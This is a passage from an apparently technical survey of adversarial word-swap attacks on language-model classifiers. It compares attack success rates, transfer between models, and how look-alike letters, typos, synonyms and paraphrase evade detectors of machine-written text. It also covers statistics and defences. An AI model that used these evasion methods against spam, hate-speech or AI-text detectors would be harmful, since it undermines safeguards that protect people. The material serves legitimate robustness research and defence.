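| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 |
| TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 |

CLARE is ahead on every measure. On Yelp, however, its lead in success rate over TextFooler is under three points, and its texts are only slightly more fluent than BERT-Attack's. (BERT-Attack's own paper implies a success rate of about 95% on Yelp, far above the 71.8% here. Such disagreements between papers are common.)

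The filtered version of TextFooler shows the advantage of using a language model to propose words, not only to check them. The filter made TextFooler's Yelp texts about as fluent as BERT-Attack's, but it removed so many candidates that the success rate fell by more than half. Few words on a fixed synonym list fit a particular sentence, whereas a masked language model proposes words that do, so many candidates remain after a fluency check.

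Perplexity is slightly biased towards the masked-model attacks, because it is lower for text made of words that are probable under a language model, and these attacks pick such words by design. But the attacks also do better on LanguageTool's counts of grammar errors.

Most of CLARE's lead over BERT-Attack comes from actions other than replacing words. With replacements alone, its success rate on AG News was only three percentage points higher than BERT-Attack's, though it still added fewer grammar errors (0.10 per text, compared with 0.25).

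### Whether the altered texts fool other classifiers

An attacker who can't query a spam filter thousands of times could train a similar classifier, attack that one, and send the texts that fool it to the real filter. This works only if the texts transfer, meaning that texts altered to fool one classifier also fool another.

Li and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between classifiers, using three classifiers per dataset. The table gives the second classifier's accuracy on texts altered to fool the first, so a high figure means little transfer. The figure in brackets is the drop from the second classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts.

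| Altered to fool | Tested on | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | BERT | 83% (−8) | 60% (−25) |
| Recurrent network | Large BERT | 87% (−11) | 59% (−27) |
| BERT | Recurrent network | 78% (−12) | 59% (−17) |
| BERT | Large BERT | 86% (−12) | 43% (−43) |
| Large BERT | Recurrent network | 75% (−15) | 60% (−16) |
| Large BERT | BERT | 71% (−20) | 45% (−40) |

(The recurrent network is an LSTM for IMDB and ESIM, a network for sentence pairs, for MNLI.)

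On IMDB, attacks transfer poorly between classifiers. Attacking a classifier directly lowers its accuracy by about 80 percentage points, while reviews altered to fool a different classifier lower it by 8 to 20. Most of the altered reviews exploit a weakness specific to one classifier, so an attacker who can't query the target loses most of the drop in accuracy.

On MNLI, texts altered to fool one version of BERT lowered the other version's accuracy by 40 points or more, over half the drop from a direct attack. This may overstate how far the two share a weakness, because some swaps may change the correct label. Human readers agreed with the original labels much less often after BERT-Attack had altered MNLI texts. When a swap changes the relation between two sentences, a good classifier should change its answer, but the test still counts that change as transfer.

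### Gradient-guided and genetic attacks in 2026

Gradient-guided attacks are white-box methods that use the classifier's gradient to find the words it is most sensitive to. Some also use the gradient to choose the replacements. Two recent comparisons include A2T, an attack that uses the gradient to rank words.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares BAE and A2T, both run with TextAttack, with the paper's own genetic attack, GAversary. GAversary takes replacement words from a counter-fitted embedding and, unlike the 2018 genetic attack, uses the surrounding words to choose among them. The targets were BERT-era classifiers, and the table gives their accuracy.

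| Dataset and target | Before | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, CNN | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
| MR, LSTM | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| MR, BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| AG News, CNN | 91.6% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 56.9% |
| AG News, LSTM | 91.6% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 62.1% |
| AG News, BERT | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

GAversary lowers accuracy the most in all six tests, but it has fewer restrictions, since it doesn't have to preserve part of speech or meet a minimum similarity. It also changed 12–21% of the words, compared with 7–14% for BAE, and Singh and colleagues noticed that it sometimes replaced "the" with "per". The result is better evidence of what an attack can do with looser constraints than of the merits of genetic search.

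A2T was the weakest of the three attacks but used by far the least compute. It needed 14 to 27 queries per text, about a quarter of BAE's count, and ran nearly four times as fast against BERT on MR.

BAE's success rate against BERT was about 14% on AG News, a set of news items, compared with 57% on MR, a set of single-sentence movie reviews. Figures in the BERT-Attack paper imply a success rate of about 89% for that attack on AG News. BAE's recipe has a much stricter similarity check than BERT-Attack's, but doesn't apply it to texts of fewer than 15 words. Some of the movie reviews are that short, while the news items average 43 words, so the check probably explains part of BAE's low success rate on news.

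Comparing BAE with A2T in the table is another test of the shared-parameter explanation, but the results are mixed and leave it unproven. BAE takes its words from BERT, while A2T takes them from an embedding. If BERT's words were less effective against BERT, BAE's lead over A2T should be smallest when BERT is the target. This is true on AG News, where the lead is 1 point against BERT and 4 and 8 points against the other targets. But on MR the lead is largest against BERT, at 23 points compared with 14 and 17.

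*WADBERT* (2026) reports a better result for a gradient-based attack. It tested attacks on a classifier that flags malicious requests sent to a website, comparing TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE-R and CLARE with A2T-MLM, the variant of A2T that takes its words from a masked language model. A2T-MLM had the highest success rate on both datasets. The classifier's accuracy after the attacks ranged from 63% to 84%, well above the 5–12% that BERT-Attack left on reviews and news.

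Both this high accuracy and the attacks' successes need careful interpretation, because a web request is closer to computer code than to prose, and a swapped word can make it invalid or harmless. The paper points out that high sentence-encoder scores (0.92 and 0.97 for BERT-Attack) don't guarantee that an altered request has valid syntax or still works as an attack.

A2T was the weakest attack in one study and A2T-MLM was the strongest in the other, so using a gradient doesn't by itself determine an attack's strength. The attack's source of replacement words and its constraints probably matter too.

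### Newer and larger classifiers

Most of these results concern BERT or older networks. The September 2025 experiments by Belde and colleagues included larger language models used as classifiers. They replaced words with WordNet synonyms, so the results show how vulnerable the models are to word swaps in general but not to a masked language model's candidates. These are the success rates with an ordinary greedy search:

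| | DistilBERT | DeBERTa | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo | T5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99% | 70% | 90% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Yelp | 98% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 74% | Not tested |

Llama 3 was correct on 92% of the IMDB reviews before the attack and about 2% afterwards. The attack changed 7% of the words and used 430 queries per success, almost the same as against the much smaller DistilBERT, so size gave no protection here. No model was consistently the most resistant, since DeBERTa did best on IMDB and T5 did best on Yelp. Llama 3 dates from 2024, however, so these figures don't show how the far stronger models of 2026 would do as classifiers.

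In the 2025 tests of misinformation classifiers by Fazla and colleagues, most successful attacks replaced just one word, whether the target was a recurrent network, BERT or RoBERTa. Successes with one to three changes were most common against the recurrent network and least common against RoBERTa. With four or more changes, the order reversed. The attack succeeded on over 99% of texts for all three targets, so the texts that RoBERTa still classified correctly after the first few swaps were misclassified after more.

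### Typos, look-alike letters and paraphrase

Researchers have made some of the broadest comparisons between kinds of attack while testing detectors of machine-written text, which are classifiers with two labels, human and machine. Students and spammers have a reason to evade these detectors and may accept awkward wording if it works.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, applied 11 kinds of alteration to texts from 11 language models, including GPT-2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Three of them represent other families of automatic attack:

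- Misspelling introduces typos. The program used a list of common misspellings, because a typo in a word like "the" would look suspicious, and altered 20% of the words that had an entry.
- Look-alike letters, also called homoglyphs, replace a character with one that looks the same. A Cyrillic "е" has a different code from a Latin "e", so the computer no longer recognises the word, although a reader sees no change. The program replaced every letter it could.
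- Paraphrase rewords whole sentences. The program used DIPPER, a language model with 11 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned to reword text and evade detectors.

A fourth alteration replaces words with synonyms that BERT proposes. The program masks each token in turn, with up to 20 tokens of context on either side, and takes BERT's 20 most probable predictions. It keeps those that have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5 in FastText word embeddings. It then makes the remaining swaps that BERT rates most probable, up to half the text's length.

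The program never queries the detector, so this is augmentation rather than an attack. Unlike the BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE recipes, it also requires a minimum similarity between the old word and the new one.

The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each detector caught. Before the test, the evaluators set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts.

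| Detector | Unaltered | BERT synonyms | Paraphrase | Misspelling | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 texts | 56.7% | 79.4% | 72.9% | 39.5% | 21.3% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 69.5% | 59.3% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 31.2% | 47.2% | 59.8% | 24.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 43.5% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 37.7% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.5% | 96.7% | 78.6% | 9.3% |

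The effect of BERT's synonyms depends on how a detector works. GLTR and Binoculars look for text that a language model can easily predict, as machine-written text tends to be. Both caught only about half as many texts after the synonyms were swapped in, probably because the swaps made the text less predictable to the detectors' own models. Binoculars did no worse on a paraphrase, perhaps because another language model had written it and its wording was just as predictable.

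The RoBERTa detector caught more machine-generated texts after synonym swaps. *RAID* gives a plausible reason. RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BERT are of the same generation and learned from similar data, so BERT's substitutes may make a newer model's text look more like the GPT-2 texts the detector trained on. An attacker who doesn't query the detector can't know whether swaps will make a text harder or easier to detect.

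Look-alike letters were the most damaging alteration for five of the six detectors. A program can easily undo them by converting each one back to the ordinary letter before the text reaches the detector, but no such conversion exists for synonyms.

### The 2025 detection challenge

Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used these texts for a public competition, described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*. Nine teams entered 23 detectors, and the organisers added four existing ones as baselines. Participants had the code for all the alterations and a large set of training texts from the same sources.

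The organisers named look-alike letters (49.2%), paraphrase (60.6%) and synonyms (61.3%) as the hardest alterations to defend against. The figures are average detection rates, again at a 5% false-alarm rate, so lower figures mean more damage. The synonyms come from the BERT procedure described above.

The average detector also missed many unaltered texts, so the effect of each attack has to be measured against a baseline. The published average on unaltered texts is 69.5%, but it includes a system that wasn't tested on altered ones. For the 26 systems in both tests, the average is 68.7%. Compared with that baseline, BERT's synonyms lowered the average by about 7 percentage points, paraphrase by 8 and look-alike letters by 20.

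Even these averages hide a large difference between types of detector. Four of the 26 systems, namely Binoculars, GLTR and two entries from a team called MOSAIC, rely on how probable a text's words are. The other 22 learned from labelled examples. Separate averages, calculated from the published results, are as follows:

| | Unaltered | BERT synonyms | Paraphrase | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
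| All 26 systems | 68.7% | 61.3% | 60.6% | 49.2% |
| 4 systems based on word probabilities | 72.1% | 31.5% | 67.4% | 59.7% |
| 22 trained systems | 68.1% | 66.7% | 59.3% | 47.3% |

Four systems account for over 80% of the average fall caused by synonyms. Synonym swaps lowered the trained detectors' scores by slightly more than one point on average, though some detectors improved. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by about nine points. Word swaps made without queries are therefore a mild threat to trained detectors, and rewording whole sentences is a more serious one.

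The alterations barely reduced the best entries' accuracy. The two winning teams, Leidos and Pangram, detected 97.7% of machine texts on average across the 11 alterations, and 98.6% and 96.2%, respectively, after synonym swaps. Both had trained on texts from the same language models and knew which alterations to expect. The result shows that developers can prepare detectors for a fixed procedure, but not that those detectors would withstand BERT-Attack or CLARE, which would query them and keep searching until they found a change that caused an error.

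The choice of texts limits the result further. Dugan and colleagues found formatting clues that made detection easier, such as numbered steps that appeared only in the machine-written recipes. When they removed the worst of these clues and retrained a RoBERTa detector, its score fell from 92.7 to 89.7. The texts also come from models from 2023 and earlier, and Dugan and colleagues warn that detectors still generalise poorly to models they haven't seen.

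*Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested a detector of machine-written text that had already trained on altered texts. The detector was built on ModernBERT, a newer encoder of the same type as BERT. Its AUROC was 0.998 for simple character changes, 0.967 for look-alike letters and 0.962 for synonyms. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

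A detector with a good AUROC can still be weak when false alarms have to be rare. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of human texts, the ModernBERT detector caught 59.3% of texts with a mixture of character changes, 53.3% with a mixture of word changes and 48.8% with a mixture of sentence changes. It caught 51.2% of texts changed by paraphrase alone. Sentence-level rewording still does more harm than word swaps, as it did with the trained detectors in the challenge, despite the newer encoder and extra training. Character changes rank lower in harm here than in the challenge, perhaps because the training covered them.

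### Rewriting by a large language model

An attacker can also ask a general-purpose language model to rewrite a text, for instance to make it sound less like a machine. The model can change the words, their order and the structure of the text. The attacker doesn't need to query the classifier unless they use its predictions to decide whether to ask for another version.

Direct comparisons with masked-model word swaps are scarce. The closest attack in these tests is DIPPER, which only rewords a text a few sentences at a time. Dugan and colleagues expect prompts that tell a model to write undetectably to become common, and they want future tests to concentrate on them. They are unsure whether the challenge's detection rates would stay high on text written this way.

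Free rewriting is also hard to compare fairly with word swaps on sentiment and topic classifiers. The share of words changed, a standard measure of how much an attack alters a text, means little when every sentence is new. A fair comparison would have human readers label both kinds of output and count only the texts that keep their original label.

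## How much the results vary

Someone who repeated a test that gave an after-attack accuracy of 5.1% would probably get a different number. The result depends on which texts are in the test set, which random words go into each text, which training run produced the classifier and which program ran the attack. A margin of error for one of these factors doesn't account for the others.

### Between test samples

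Suppose a classifier is right on a share p of n randomly chosen texts after an attack. The standard error is the typical distance between this share and the share for all texts of the same kind:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

BERT-Attack reduced a classifier's accuracy to 5.1% on 1,000 Yelp reviews, which gives a standard error of √(0.051 × 0.949/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. BAE-R reduced a classifier's accuracy to 36% on Amazon reviews. Every Amazon accuracy in the BAE paper is a whole percentage, which suggests a test set of 100 texts. With 100 texts, the standard error would be √(0.36 × 0.64/100), or 4.8 percentage points.

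The true share lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, which gives a range of 3.7% to 6.5% for the Yelp result and 26% to 46% for the Amazon result. TextFooler's 30% on the same Amazon reviews is well inside the second range. Halving the standard error takes four times as many texts. The formula fails at the extremes. For example, if an attack fools the classifier on all 1,000 texts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true accuracy could still be as high as about 0.3%.

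Two attacks on the same texts need a different calculation. On Yelp, BERT-Attack left 51 of 1,000 reviews correctly classified and TextFooler left 66. What matters is how many reviews only one of them changed successfully. If b reviews withstood only TextFooler and c withstood only BERT-Attack, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If all 51 reviews that withstood BERT-Attack also withstood TextFooler, then 15 reviews withstood only TextFooler and none withstood only BERT-Attack. The difference of 1.5 points is then 3.9 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If no review withstood both attacks, then 66 withstood only TextFooler and 51 withstood only BERT-Attack, and the same difference is only 1.4 standard errors. The published totals fit both cases, so only the results for each review could show which attack was stronger.

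Human checks add sampling error. Suppose an attack has a success rate of 94.7%, and readers confirm the original label for 85 of 100 sampled successes. The corrected success rate is 0.947 × 0.85 ≈ 80%, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the small number of texts checked, so checking more texts would improve the estimate far more than attacking more.

### Between random swaps of one text

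A worst-case search can't measure this kind of variation. A greedy search like BERT-Attack's has no random step, so a second run on the same classifier gives the same altered text. The variants it tries along the way aren't typical either. A genetic search or simulated annealing can end with a different text each time, but the spread between runs is a property of the search rather than the classifier.

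To measure the spread, a tester has to draw variants at random, for example with TextAttack's Augmenter, and classify all of them. Take a review with a 94% probability of being positive, which is the correct label, and ten random variants with these invented probabilities:

95%, 93%, 92%, 91%, 90%, 88%, 85%, 78%, 61%, 37%

The mean is 81%, the standard deviation is 18 points, and one variant in ten changes the prediction. The mean alone doesn't show whether the prediction changes, because another review could have the same mean with every variant between 75% and 87% and no change in prediction. The median is 89%, higher than the mean because a single bad variant pulls the mean down. A worst-case search over the same ten variants would return only the variant at 37% and count the review as a failure.

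Ten variants are too few to estimate the share that changes the prediction. If that share is 10%, the standard error with ten texts is 9.5 percentage points. Variants of the same review tend to succeed or fail together, so ten variants each of 100 reviews provide less information than 1,000 independent texts. The tester should calculate the share for each review, then the standard error of the mean share across the 100 reviews.

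Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, turned this kind of sampling into a formal measure. (The lead author is not the Yang who led the BESA paper.) For a text and a limit of r swaps, they define

PR = (variants with the correct prediction) / (all variants with at most r swaps)

An attack only has to find one wrong prediction, whereas PR requires a count of them all, which is impractical for a long text. Yang, Huang and colleagues therefore estimate PR from N variants drawn at random. The estimate is within ε of the true value with a probability above 1 − δ if

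N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, N is 738, however long the text is.

On IMDB, attacks fooled a BERT classifier on more than 89.7% of reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90.66% of the neighbourhoods around reviews, the classifier withstood random word swaps with a probability above 0.9. Most reviews therefore have a variant that fools the classifier, but such variants are rare. Yang, Huang and colleagues suggest this is one reason classifiers that are easy to attack still work well on ordinary, noisy text.

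The sampling rule affects what PR measures. With 20 replaceable words, nine substitutes for each and a limit of three swaps, 98% of variants have exactly three swaps because there are far more combinations of three. A sample drawn evenly from all variants therefore gives almost no information about single-word changes.

### Repeated masking in Bangla

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked Bangla sentiment classifiers. Their word-swap attack deletes each token in turn to find the important ones, masks those, and fills the gaps with words from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked language model. They repeated the masking and filling about ten times per text to reduce the influence of chance.

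The printed algorithm has no random step. It sorts the variants by success and keeps at most ten, so the kept variants are not a random sample. The share of successes is higher among them than among all the variants the algorithm tried.

Ahmed and colleagues also report that the classifier's confidence averaged 50.5% after successful attacks. After failed attacks it averaged 74.7%, compared with 77.3% before. These averages cover six test runs, apparently the word swap and two sentence-rewording attacks, each on two datasets. After a successful attack, the confidence is for the wrong label the classifier now predicts. The figures therefore don't give the mean or spread of the correct label's probability under word swaps.

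The word swap succeeded in 25.6% of 160 cases from a dataset the classifier hadn't trained on and 30.5% of 190 cases from one it had. The 4.9-point difference is about one standard error, so for the word swap it could easily be chance, though Ahmed and colleagues find it striking that their attacks confuse the classifier more on familiar data.

### Counting the single words that change a prediction

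Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that about two thirds of BAE's and CLARE's successful attacks on MR changed only one word, as did more than a third on AG News. They therefore measured robustness to single-word changes directly.

They start from the texts that the classifier labels correctly and try every word in its vocabulary in place of every word in each text. For a word w, κ(w) is the share of texts whose prediction w can change from at least one position. The robustness measure ρ is the share of text–word pairs in which the word can't change the prediction from any position. The two are related by

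ρ = 1 − (average of κ over the vocabulary)

For example, two texts and a vocabulary of five words make ten pairs. If the prediction can change for three of them, ρ is 70%.

The measure ρ includes swaps that change a text's meaning or make it less fluent, so putting "terrible" into a positive review lowers ρ even when the classifier is right to change its answer. Even a perfect classifier would therefore score below 100%. ρ is most useful for comparing classifiers on the same texts.

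Testing every swap on one graphics processor took 197 hours for AG News, giving a ρ of 90.9%, and 115 hours for MR, giving 83.8%. Xu and colleagues therefore also built a faster estimate, which uses gradients to predict which swaps are most likely to change the label, tests those first and stops after a long run of failures. Because it misses some successful swaps, it can only overestimate ρ. It gave 91.5% for AG News and 86.4% for MR.

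SP-Attack picks the 50 words with the highest κ and tries each one at every position in a text. Among the variants that change the prediction, it selects one that is fluent and similar to the original. The attack counts as a success only if the variant's sentence-encoder similarity to the original is above 0.8. Human annotators judged that 87% of its outputs on AG News and 93% on MR kept the original label.

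The defence, SP-Defense, trains the classifier further on altered texts. Half of each training batch contains single-word swaps chosen as most harmful using the gradient. The other half mixes original texts, random swaps and swaps to words more common under other labels. The table shows the results for BERT before and after the defence. SST-2 consists of movie-review sentences, and the last dataset consists of texts labelled for hate speech.

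| | ρ, training texts | ρ, test texts | SP-Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.5% → 97.4% | 90.1% → 94.1% | 82.7% → 33.7% |
| MR | 86.4% → 99.8% | 77.2% → 83.1% | 93.5% → 61.8% |
| SST-2 | 74.7% → 90.0% | 76.6% → 80.5% | 82.1% → 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 72.6% → 96.6% | 71.4% → 92.5% | 92.1% → 64.4% |

On average, ρ rose by 14.6 points for BERT and 13.9 for DistilBERT on training texts, but by only 8.7 and 8.4 points on test texts. The journal version by Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) presents the training gains first, but the test figures are the better guide because the classifier had been trained on altered versions of the training texts. On MR, the classifier withstood 99.8% of the text–word pairs from the training set but only 83.1% of those from the test set.

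The table also shows why ρ and the attack success rate can't replace each other. Even at a ρ of 90.1%, about 3,000 words in a 30,000-word vocabulary can change the prediction for an average AG News item, and an attack needs only one that passes its checks. With DistilBERT on MR, the defence raised ρ on test texts from 72.7% to 79.6%, while SP-Attack's success rate stayed at about 73%.

### Between training runs

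Fine-tuning starts from random weights in the new final layer and usually goes through the texts in random order, so two classifiers trained on the same data with the same settings differ. Even if they are similarly accurate on ordinary texts, they may not be similarly accurate under attack.

Morris and colleagues encountered this when they tested adversarial training on MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from the dataset's 9,595 training sentences, and their strict version of TextFooler produced 825. They fine-tuned BERT models for ten epochs (passes through the data), five on the original data and five on each of the two sets enlarged with adversarial examples. They then ran both attacks on all 15 models with 1,000 test sentences.

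Morris and colleagues found that, on average, adversarial training made no significant difference to robustness. But in their supplement, they report large differences between models trained on the same data from different random starts, and between epochs. Jin and colleagues had earlier reported that adversarial training with TextFooler helped. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin's team may have trained only one model per training set and happened to see an improvement.

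Suppose five ordinary classifiers have after-attack accuracies of 6%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 14%, and five with adversarial training have 8%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 16%. The means are 10% and 12%, and the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so there is no clear effect. A researcher who trained only one classifier of each kind could find anything from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 6. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the differences come from the classifiers. Developers should also decide which epoch to test before they see the attack results, or they may select one that did well by chance.

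Few comparisons of defences report how much results vary across repeated runs. Ahmed and colleagues used only one random seed, which they list as a limitation, and they call repeating the work with several seeds the most important next step. Xu and colleagues give one figure per classifier in their main table, and some are hard to interpret. On MR, training with random word swaps lowered SP-Attack's success rate against BERT from 93.5% to 84.2% but raised it against DistilBERT from 73.2% to 92.2%. The training may affect the two models differently, or one of the runs may have been unusual.

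### Between implementations

The largest discrepancies are between papers that report the same attack. BERT-Attack's own paper implies a success rate of 94.7% on Yelp. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran it for comparison with CLARE, they measured 71.8%. With about 1,000 reviews in each test, the difference of 23 points is far too large for sampling error. They used the program that BERT-Attack's designers had published, so a faulty rewrite isn't the cause. But they changed almost everything around it:

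| | Li and colleagues | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 157 words on average | At most 100 words |
| Similarity check | Whole text, after the attack | 15 words around the change, for each candidate |
| Punctuation | Probably removed, as in TextFooler's test data | Kept |
| Target | BERT, 95.6% accurate | Another BERT classifier, 95.9% accurate |

Each of the first three differences probably made the attack harder. A shorter review has fewer words to replace, and the 15-word check rejects more candidates. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that removing punctuation makes a classifier more vulnerable. The two targets were almost equally accurate, but they came from separate training runs and may have differed in robustness.

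Text length is probably not the main reason for the difference. AG News items average fewer than 50 words in both papers, so a 100-word limit excludes few of them, yet BERT-Attack's success rate on them falls from 89% to 63%. On MNLI, it falls only from about 86% to 83%. Because the drop varies by dataset, no fixed correction can convert one paper's figures into the other's.

Even the ranking of attacks can change. On Yelp, BERT-Attack is ahead of TextFooler by 1.6 points in its own paper and behind by 5.2 points in the CLARE paper. Morris and colleagues found a similar reversal between TextFooler and the 2018 genetic attack. TextFooler looked stronger in published results, but when both searches used TextFooler's constraints on MR, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. TextFooler's apparent lead in success had come from its looser constraints.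 Its greedy search did need far fewer queries, 77 per text compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

BAE's results vary widely on short texts. Results in four papers imply success rates of 41%, 48%, 57% and 83% for replacing words in MR sentences against BERT. On AG News, the rates from three papers are much closer, at 14%, 14% and 19%. BAE's similarity check has a gap for short texts, which could explain why the rates vary more on MR. Xu and colleagues, who measured the 41% rate, also required every successful attack to meet a minimum similarity.

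Success rates also vary by target model. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports rates from 30% to 78% for widely used open-source classifiers. In destroR's later tests, BAE succeeded on 64.2% of texts against BanglishBERT and 40.2% against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, though both had been adversarially trained. The destroR word swap succeeded on only 0.2% of texts across five such models. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this low rate to XLM-RoBERTa's weak substitutes and recommend a masked language model trained on Bangla.

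### What to state with a result

A reader can interpret and repeat a word-swap test only if its report includes:

- Texts: the dataset, the number of texts and how the tester selected them, their average length, and any change to capitals or punctuation.
- Target: the exact model, its accuracy before the attack, the number of training runs and the epoch tested. With several runs, the mean and standard deviation of after-attack accuracy.
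- Attack: the program and version, the masked language model, the number of candidates per word, the query limit, and every constraint with its threshold. For a similarity check, also which stretch of text it compares and what happens to short texts.
- Outcome: the numbers of successful, failed and skipped texts, after-attack accuracy with its standard error, and the share of sampled successes that kept their label according to human readers, with the sample size.
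- Random variants, if the test includes them: the sampling rule, the number per text, the mean and standard deviation of the correct label's probability, and the share that changed the prediction.

Publishing the original text, altered text and prediction for every case lets others compare attacks text by text and later apply a stricter check without rerunning the attack.

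## How the altered texts compare with hand-built test data

A word-swap attack changes a few words in an existing labelled text, so it can't test a classifier on constructions that the original collection lacks. If few reviews in the test set read like "I expected to hate it, but I didn't", few altered reviews will. A person who builds test data by hand can write such a sentence and decide its correct label.

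### Templates

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a method from software engineering, where testers check a program one function at a time. With their tool, CheckList, the tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, and writes templates for each of them. One template for sentiment classifiers is

I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}.

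A template produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences if its first slot takes "didn't" or "can't say I", its second takes "love" or "like", and its third takes "food", "flight" or "service". All 12 are negative because the tester chose the slots to make them negative.

CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with known labels. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a place name, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive.

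CheckList also uses a masked language model. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". An attack gets the same mixture of synonyms and opposites, but in CheckList a person sorts the words into positive and negative lists before the classifier runs on any of them.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services and BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on SST-2. The table gives the share of cases each system got wrong in four of the tests.

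| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional. | 45.4% | 62.4% | 68.0% | 38.8% | 30.0% |

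Most of these failures on negation would not show up in an ordinary test set. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. It evidently handles the forms of negation common in movie reviews, but not every form.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a similar set for hate-speech classifiers. They identified 59 functions to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then kept 29. Eighteen cover kinds of hateful text, and eleven cover harmless text that resembles it, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. The finished set has 3,728 cases.

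Two BERT classifiers, trained on different collections of tweets, got 63.2% and 60.2% of the cases right. On negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die", they got 12.8% and 12.0% right. Perspective, a commercial service from Google Jigsaw, got 3.8%. Another service, SiftNinja, got 96.2%, but only because it labelled nearly everything harmless, and it detected just 9.0% of the hateful cases.

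Templates also allow a controlled comparison, because the tester can change one slot and keep the rest of the sentence the same. Röttger and colleagues put seven groups into the same templates. One of the BERT classifiers correctly labelled 34.9% of the cases about women and 69–74% of those about each of the other groups. A word-swap attack changes whichever words fool the classifier, so its results can't show a difference like this.

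### Small edits by experts

A contrast set consists of a test example and one or more slightly edited versions, whose correct label is usually different. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues made such sets for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). The editors were researchers who knew the data well, in most cases its creators. They made one negative IMDB review positive by changing "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious" and rewriting the verdict that the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience.

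A BERT classifier got 93.8% of the original IMDB reviews right and 84.2% of the 488 edited ones. Gardner and colleagues also report a consistency of 77.8%, which is the share of sets in which the classifier got every version right.

BERT misclassified 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions. If it never misclassified both versions of the same review, it would get both right in 78.0% of pairs, which is almost exactly the measured consistency. (The small gap may come from rounding or from a slightly different set of originals.) BERT therefore almost never got both versions of a review wrong. When it failed, it typically gave them the same label, as if the edit had made no difference.

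### Rewrites by crowd workers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton gave a similar task to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Each worker had to reverse the sentiment of an IMDB review while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The result is a counterfactual version, which the same person might have written after the opposite experience.

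An LSTM trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of the original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, little better than guessing. An LSTM trained only on rewritten reviews scored 89.1% on rewritten reviews and 62.5% on originals. Each had apparently learned clues, such as a film's genre, that matched the labels in its own training data but no longer did once workers had reversed the opinions. BERT's accuracy dropped less on reviews, but on SNLI's sentence pairs it fell by more than 30 percentage points when workers had rewritten the first sentence.

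### Texts written to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people acted as the attackers, writing sentence pairs that a current model would get wrong and explaining their answers. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

One pair begins with a short biography of a Slovakian fashion model who has appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia* twice. The second sentence is "Filipcikova lives in Italy". The correct label is neutral, because the biography doesn't mention where she lives, but classifiers labeled the pair a contradiction.

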